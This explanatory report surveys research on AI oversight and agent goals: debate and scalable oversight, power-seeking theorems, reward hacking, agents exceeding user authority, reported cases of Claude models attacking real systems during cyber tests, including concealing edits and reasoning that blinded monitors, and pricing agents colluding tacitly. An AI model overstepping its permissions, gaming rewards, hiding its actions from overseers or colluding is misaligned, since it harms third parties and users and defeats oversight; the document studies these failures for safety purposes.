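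The proof considers a step where the AI does at least as well by playing as by asking. Playing there does not lower the potential. It does not lower the remainder either, so the human is no worse off.

The hard part is meeting the theorem's conditions. The simplest way is to give both players the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In one experiment, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Asking and overseeing together lower the score by 0.2, so if they reliably prevent an unsafe action, they are worthwhile whenever its probability is above 0.4% (ignoring later steps). But with identical scores the theorem is close to a truism, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other.

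Overman and Bayati also prove weaker results for players whose interests differ slightly. Suppose each player's reward at each step can differ from a shared reward by at most 0.01, and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before. If the AI benefits from switching to playing, the switch could still lower the human's total reward by up to 4 points, because small conflicts of interest can add up over many decisions.

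In the first experiment, the researchers put lava in the path of an agent that had already learned an efficient route across a grid. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the route, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Safety violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the agent's rate of asking and the human's rate of overseeing fell from about half of steps to 28%. So an overseer who is worse at the task can still keep an agent safe, as long as they can recognise danger.

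The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant follows vague instructions using tools such as email or smart locks. Two language models played the AI and the human. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. This is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate on when oversight is needed, but weak evidence about human supervision, because no people took part and the scenarios guaranteed a safe next step whenever the AI asked and the other model oversaw.

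### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a reason to doubt that a supervisor can always respond well to a more capable system. According to *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), whoever controls something with ten states needs an appropriate response to each.

In a simple version of the law, if a system can go wrong in *D* ways that each need a different response, and the supervisor has *R* responses, at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain possible. Suppose the bakery's agent can go wrong in 12 such ways and the manager can only approve, refuse or suspend. The manager wants only one outcome, but at least four remain possible however the manager uses these three responses. More effort helps only if it gives the manager more responses.

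*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the law to people supervising groups of AI agents and concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". The agents' variety grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy, while a person's capacity stays fixed. Ten agents with four possible states each have 4¹⁰, or just over a million, combined states.

That conclusion is too strong, because a supervisor need not respond differently to every combination. If stopping all ten agents is always safe, that one response works for every dangerous state, and the supervisor only has to recognise danger in time. The law is more of a problem when stopping the agents is itself harmful, as it might be in a hospital or a power grid.

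The management theorist Stafford Beer concluded from the law that an organisation can reduce the variety of what it supervises or amplify the variety of the supervisor. Giving agents fewer permissions is an example of the first, and using AI to help people check AI is an example of the second.

### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight is a family of methods in which a weaker supervisor, often helped by AI, checks the work of a stronger system. People hope it will work largely because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. The computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof is an extreme case, since the checker needed no mathematical insight.

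In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge would need to read in an ideal case. One debater writes out every step of a long calculation, the other points to a single step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation made of *s* logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which give the number of the disputed gate, its output and its two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

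The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge checks the disputed step without error. A disagreement over whether a three-year flour contract is wise does not break down into logic gates, and the judge might have to weigh two reasonable-sounding forecasts of the wheat price.

### How oversight scales with the gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability between supervisor and AI widens. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, the weaker player wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). At a gap of 400 points, this is about 9%.

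The gap between two models at a particular task may differ from the gap in their general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for playing the overseer and the opponent in each game. They propose that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model has nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two superintelligent players would always draw.

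They fitted such lines to four games and used them to estimate the overseer's chance of success at a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a role-played AI from escaping | 9.4% |

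A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the estimated benefit of debate over guessing at this gap is under two percentage points, although debate looks far better than the rest.

These estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The Elo formula shows when this helps. If models of equal ability are evenly matched in the game, overseeing across a 400-point gap in one step succeeds about 9% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, so the overall chance falls to 6%. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points when abilities are equal, overseeing across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. Nesting is therefore useful mainly for tasks that already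 favour the overseer, and even then too many steps lower the chance of success.

The risk of an oversight failure also accumulates over time. If oversight has a one in ten chance of failing with each new generation of models, the chance that it has never failed drops below half after seven generations.

The percentages in the table are rough. Engels and colleagues told models to play the opponent, and a misaligned model may behave differently. They also tested only single steps of oversight, not whole chains, and their models are well behind those of December 2026. Their finding that the effect of general ability depends on the task is more likely to hold. In the debates shown in their main results, better models made better judges but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, the side hiding the flaw gained more from general ability than the side looking for it.

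### Newer evidence on weak supervisors

Experiments in 2026 tested debate in more detail but did not repeat the four games. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose solutions to coding and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge. In three of five pairings of models, the judge performed better with a critic than with the proposer alone, by about 14 to 16 percentage points under the main set-up. The critic made no significant difference in the other two.

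Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the second condition makes sense because a judge who cannot or does not check claims has to rely on what two stronger systems say. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

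People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not improve accuracy. When the researchers combined several people's answers after a debate by weighted voting, accuracy reached 65.3%.

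These gains are real, but a human judge who is right on 58% of two-way choices is still wrong on 42%. An agent in the off-switch example would have no reason to defer to such a judge. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful for training models than for judging finished answers. When a weaker AI judge scores a model's answers during training, the model can learn to get high scores without being right, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with such a judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6%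 to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and accuracy held up for much longer.

In early runs without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic learned to exploit a bias in the judge and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a word limit, but the limit also stopped the critic from explaining complicated points. They could tell that something had gone wrong because the problems were mathematical and they knew the correct answers. A company training a model to give strategic advice would not have known answers to check against.

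The weakest judges may do better when AI advisers collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

General ability may not be the main limit on an AI supervisor, contrary to what a simple Elo model would suggest. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task with a known best possible score. They scored 30 to 49 points below it, and the more capable models were not detectably better, though a sample of nine can reveal only a large effect. For the seven models tested with and without instructions on what to compare, the instructions closed 61% of the gap. Some failures of oversight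 may therefore be easy to fix, at least where people already know what to look for.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI reviewers, a simpler arrangement in which no opponent challenges the agent.

### What changes with many agents

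Most of these models have one supervisor and one system, or two debaters who answer a single question. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two robots, each of which can act or ask a human to decide. In an equilibrium of this game, neither robot would do better by changing its own choice alone. The paper calls the pair corrigible if the only equilibrium is for both to ask.

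When each robot's best action does not depend on what the other does, both will ask the human under some combinations of uncertainty and human reliability. When the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, a robot sometimes becomes *more* willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational, the reverse of the single-robot result. A company that tested each of its agents separately could therefore be wrong about how they would behave together.

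Overman and Bayati suggest that their guarantee could extend to many agents and people if they were all in one potential game, but they leave the proof to future work. This condition would be hard to meet because, for example, a bakery's purchasing agent and a mill's sales agent negotiate for different prices, and no single designer sets the incentives of both.

Engels and colleagues note that debate assumes the debaters will really oppose each other, whereas advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the same language model argued both sides. All these models of oversight also fix each agent's objective in advance, so they do not cover goals that agents set for themselves.

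## How an AI system comes to pursue goals no one gave it

Most of the goals that an AI agent sets for itself come from its task. A bakery's purchasing agent looks for a second yeast supplier only because someone told it to keep the shops stocked. Theorists have argued that some of these subgoals are predictable because they would help with almost any task, and that the dangerous subgoals are among them. An agent can also learn unwanted aims in training, go beyond what its user authorised, or invent goals because somebody built it to.

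### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different kinds of goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012. He argued that some subgoals make success more likely for many different final goals and in many situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This thesis, called *instrumental convergence*, concerns only subgoals.

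An agent's tendency to gather resources depends on its task. An agent told to earn as much as possible can always use more money and time, while one told to order 200 kilograms of flour by Friday has little use for either once the flour is on its way. Gathering resources also has drawbacks, because it takes effort and may attract attention.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, without any such takeover. A drive in Omohundro's sense may fail to appear because something counteracts it, or because a modest amount of computing is enough to achieve the goal.

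### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized part of this argument. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, and a reward function that assigns rewards to states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Power is roughly the ability to do well under many different reward functions, so a person tied to a chair has little power, whatever their goals.

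Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single final outcome, A. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any one of three final outcomes, B, C or D. If the rewards for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome has a one in four chance of being the best, so the probability that the best outcome lies behind the right door is three in four. With *n* outcomes behind the right door, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1).

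The theorems do not require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 9, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The left door is better only when A has the 9, and swapping the rewards of A and B then makes the right door better. Each assignment that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right, so at least half of all assignments favour the right. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this "at least half" kind. Swapping A's reward with C's or D's works equally well, so each assignment that favours the left door has three such partners, and the split is 18 to 6. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses such extra symmetries to strengthen "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" in a toy example. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for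 Pac-Man to die immediately.

Suppose outcome A is being switched off. If the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, then under most reward functions it will choose the door that keeps it running, because being off is a single outcome while staying on leads to many. This result depends on how the choices are laid out.

### From optimal policies to trained models

Designers do not choose rewards at random, so the proportion of reward functions that favour power is not the probability that a real system will seek it. The bakery's programmers could give the highest reward to stopping when told, and it would not matter that most of the other reward functions they might have written favour carrying on. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that theorems of this kind fall well short of establishing that AI systems will disempower people.

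In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and finds support for only part of what Bostrom predicted. Rational agents with random desires are biased towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance, and making choices that give them more choices later. Gallow finds no such general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

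Trained models are not optimal policies. A company adjusts a language model until it scores well, but the finished model need not maximise that score. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner treated optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and extended the theory to learned policies in a separate chapter. He has since criticised using the original theorem about optimal policies as evidence about trained models.

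Despite these objections, keeping options open still helps with many goals. But the theorems cannot be used to predict how often a particular model will keep its options open, because that depends on what its training rewarded.

### Training that rewards results however reached

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score. If the score depends only on the result, training can encourage reward hacking. For example, if honest work passes a test 60% of the time and tampering with the test passes 95% of the time, training will favour tampering. The model may also learn a broader habit, such as treating every rule as an obstacle.

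In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported testing models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The simulation gave each model a security exercise that it could complete only by attacking an outside system. None of eight Claude models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward-hack did so in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that reward hacking can spread to much more serious behaviour, though the researchers made the training extreme and the attack easy on purpose.

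Anthropic also searched its training records for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a constraint and then justifies getting around it. Mild forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes from Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. In one episode, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. In some flawed exercises where the intended solution was unavailable, the model tried guessing passwords or making up data instead.

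If the rewards had been steadily strengthening the habit, the rates should have risen during training, but they did not. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did find that adding a different kind of exercise to training reduced biased reasoning. In some of these exercises, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure.

### Agents that exceed their authority

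An agent can also do things its user never authorised while trying to help with a task the user gave it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait apparently dropped out of the model's working memory as it processed the mail. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

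Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overstep in situations like this. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions fall outside it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. One agent completed the task by reporting the correct fix, but it had first exceeded its authority by posting a reply under the user's name that contained sensitive code.

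The test environment did not block unauthorised actions, and agents could always complete the task without them. Agents could also consult a simulated user, who refused unauthorised proposals but did not volunteer where the limits were. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and memory), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. An AI judge found unauthorised actions in 19.2% of the runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. A person who independently labelled 100 of the runs agreed with the judge on 97.

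More capable agents were not necessarily more obedient. Three of the models completed about 95% of their tasks, but 19.1% of all completed runs included an unauthorised action. Raising the reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.1% instead of 19.3%. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Security measures designed only to detect attackers would therefore miss many unauthorised actions.

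Agents that consulted the user before finishing still overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. It does not prove that asking reduced overstepping, because whatever makes an agent ask may also make it more careful.

The tasks reproduce situations in which agents have overstepped before, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. Even for those situations it could be too low, because the judge looked only for actions on a list written in advance. Each run was limited to five minutes, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work for days. The simulated user always answered patiently, unlike tired supervisors who approve whatever an agent proposes.

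Most of these actions look like subgoals that the AI system chose and that went beyond what it was allowed to do. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash was assigned to find a sales target in its workspace. To find the figure, it searched outside the workspace without authorisation and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

### Systems built to invent goals, and agents with no task

Some researchers want AI systems to choose their own goals. *Autotelic* agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", imitate the way children at play set themselves challenges. An autotelic agent generates a goal, tries to reach it, judges the result and uses what it has learned to pick another. Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed such agents in 2022. *Open-ended learning* is a wider effort to build systems that keep producing new challenges without a fixed end point.

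Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, set its own tasks in the video game Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 proposed each task based on what the agent had and could already do, wrote code to carry it out, and stored the code that worked in a library of skills. No person told Voyager which tool to make next, but its designers had instructed it to discover as many diverse things as possible, so the goals it invented still served a final goal that people had given it.

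A more direct test is to give agents no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider let language-model agents run in a continuous loop with a memory but no assigned task. Across 18 runs with six models, the agents each settled into one of three patterns: carrying out projects over many cycles, investigating their own thinking, or speculating about their own nature. The pattern depended strongly on the model.

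These projects come closer to independent final goals than anything else in this section, since no task explains them. But they are weak evidence of lasting aims, because an agent that has to keep going must produce something, and a project that fills the time may not continue after the run ends. Each model tended towards its own pattern, which suggests habits left by training. Eighteen runs are too few to show how those habits would change with a different prompt or different tools.

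### Four break-ins by Claude models

Evidence from real systems is more worrying, although it concerns agents that did have a task. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of roughly 481 million records of model activity found no others of similar severity. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The instructions did not say which systems it was allowed to target. Each model worked alone, and each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

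Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised its mistake. It may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

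Claude Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

In July, Anthropic had taken such statements largely at face value and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that account in September after rerunning the model from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the surrounding task, were much more likely to read them as signs of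 a real system. This suggests that the task influenced the model's conclusion more than the evidence did.

The biased reasoning also made the behaviour harder to catch. One of the AI models Anthropic uses as monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, but about half of them when the reasoning was removed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

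The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a similar exercise. This time the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and had also switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 attempts to hack third parties across the models tested, and reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

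In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. But when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to AISI's first report on the incident, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases.

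*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's full analysis. The researchers took the summary of past work that the agent relied on once its working memory filled up, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 would, if asked, say more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

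The researchers then added a section that plainly told the model not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25 runs. This direct prohibition usually worked where information about harm had not, but three failures are still too many when a supervisor has given an explicit order.

Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's thinking a form of "motivated reasoning". When the model was asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers included the argument that the project was probably a planted target because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. However, many human developers keep such files. The argument that the exercise had to be solvable appeared in 34% of answers, and it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not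 a real person. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model complete a task, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not increase during training, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

To see how common the behaviour was, researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises in which the models could attack an outside party but were not allowed to.

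| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when the attack did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
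| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that held back for practical reasons might attack once it became more capable. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, so their better behaviour may come partly from recognising the test.

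### New goals or reckless pursuit of old ones

Both investigations suggest that the models recklessly pursued goals they had been assigned. Anthropic found no evidence of any goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's bias was probably towards completing its task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. Consistent with this, the fake accounts and the malicious package were means of reaching the secret data. Opus 4.6 also tried to abandon its task, which an agent with some private purpose would have had little reason to do. Clues that an attack was unauthorised also made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue.

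The evidence cannot rule out other motives. Both teams relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading. Every run also had a task that could explain what the model did, so neither incident gave a model much opportunity to reveal an independent goal.

The finding that AI systems chose only their subgoals also offers limited reassurance. The usual remedy for a bad subgoal is to give clearer information and instructions, but Mythos 5 kept attacking after receiving a great deal of information. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But in Anthropic's simulations of ordinary work, such as software and data engineering, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in about 60% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

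### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists have often said these agents went rogue. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covered the AISI incident for Scientific American under the headline "AI agents went 'rogue' again". In Techdirt, Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues.

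The incidents partly support Moody. "Rogue" suggests a servant turning against a master, whereas these models were trying to do what their testers had asked. The word also draws attention away from the people who left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* similarly observes that models do not necessarily go rogue on their own, but that people can easily set them up to run an attack.

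In AISI's first report, staff wrote that they could not yet tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real, but that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new" and deserved attention for that reason alone. Malicious code does the same harm to a maintainer who accepts it whether the agent wanted to finish an exercise or had developed a purpose of its own. Zhang and colleagues make a related claim, that an agent wrongs its user by exceeding its permission even if nothing bad follows.

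The best way to prevent another incident depends on the agent's motive. If an agent attacks outsiders only because it cannot complete its task honestly, testers can look for the problem by setting impossible tasks, and developers can reward models for giving up on such tasks. Neither measure would be enough for an agent with a final goal of its own, which might behave well in every such test and pursue that goal elsewhere.

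## How AI agents coordinate without a human coordinator

The Claude models that broke into outside systems each worked alone. But agents increasingly share markets, forums and projects with other agents, and they can end up acting together without anyone arranging it. A group of interacting agents is a *multi-agent system*, whether or not anyone designed it as one.

To act together, agents need a way to affect or signal one another, and a reason to cooperate when each could gain by not cooperating. They also need shared conventions so that their actions fit together, and a division of labour if the job is too big for one agent. For the group to adopt an aim that no person gave it, the aim must have some way to spread among the agents. Experiments show that agents can find a signal and a reason to cooperate with almost no help, but the evidence that aims spread is much weaker.

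### Why rivals can cooperate without an agreement

Suppose two rival bakeries each let an AI agent set their bread prices every morning. Both agents are told to earn as much as possible for their owner. If both charge a high price, each bakery makes a profit of 10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it makes 15 that day. If both charge a low price, each makes 5.

An agent that cared only about today would undercut. But the other agent can respond tomorrow with a low price of its own, so a single gain of 5 could cost 5 on every later day. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to each day's profit relative to the day before. Keeping the price high for ever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting once and then facing low prices for ever is worth 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good if

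δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating, and the bottom is the cheating profit minus the punishment profit. Economists call the resulting cooperation *tacit collusion*. The agents exchange no messages and make no agreement. Each only has to notice the other's price cuts and expect the other to respond to its own.

Slow detection makes collusion harder. If the rival took two days to notice a price cut, the threshold would rise to about 0.71. Having more sellers also makes it harder. The threshold is 1 − 1/*n* if *n* bakeries share the profit equally, an undercutter takes all of it for a day, and the price war that follows leaves none for anyone. That is 0.75 for four bakeries and 0.9 for ten. Frequent repricing makes collusion easier because the next round comes sooner. A seller who discounts the future by 5% a year and reprices daily has a δ above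 0.999, so impatience is unlikely to stop software from colluding.

The calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that they will arise. A permanent price war is also stable, because if one agent always charges the low price, its rival does best by matching it. Only experiments can show which outcome real agents reach.

### Pricing agents that were never told to collude

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simulated sellers using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note that such algorithms need long, costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit. They therefore tested language models,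 which can set prices without extra training.

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw its own sales and profits, both agents' prices for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was a computer, and the agents could not send each other messages.

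Prices still rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions that Fish and colleagues tried, with 21 runs of each. When the instructions stressed profit a second time, the two sellers' combined profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Prices were lower when the instructions instead pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. A merchant could easily choose the first wording without thinking of collusion. The researchers found similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026.

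The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because those 239 sentences were a tiny fraction of the 88,419 the agents wrote, Fish and colleagues also tested whether such sentences affected prices. They rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose on average by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much.

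The agents' punishments were far milder than the permanent price war in the bakery calculation. In the runs with higher prices, when one seller cut its price by a dollar, the other's next price was about ten cents lower on average. The formula helps explain why collusion can be profitable, but it does not describe the strategy these agents used.

Evidence also comes from a real market. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, and a study described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's language models. Language models may also use other ways to communicate when they have them. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs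 in which language models did so to collude.

### How the same model can compete or collude

Some ways of setting up an agent lead to much lower prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller, so even a slightly lower price wins every customer. In this market, most standard learning algorithms eventually drove prices close to cost.

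Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, leaving consumers with 15% of the total gains from trade. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and changed their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds competed much harder, leaving consumers with 95%.

In a second market, where customers did not all choose the cheapest seller, the researchers changed the set-up piece by piece. They measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the index, and so did summarising the history. The full set of changes lowered it to 0.13. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

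The information the agents had also affected their written reasoning. When they had full histories and could see the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and could not see the rival's prices.

Hiding rivals' prices from agents does not always keep prices competitive, though. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, because the rival kept charging them. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with competitive prices below about 0.13 and a ceiling of 0.36. Prices can also rise without strategic reasoning. Two copies of a simple learning rule called UCB, each learning only from its own profits, settled near the ceiling.

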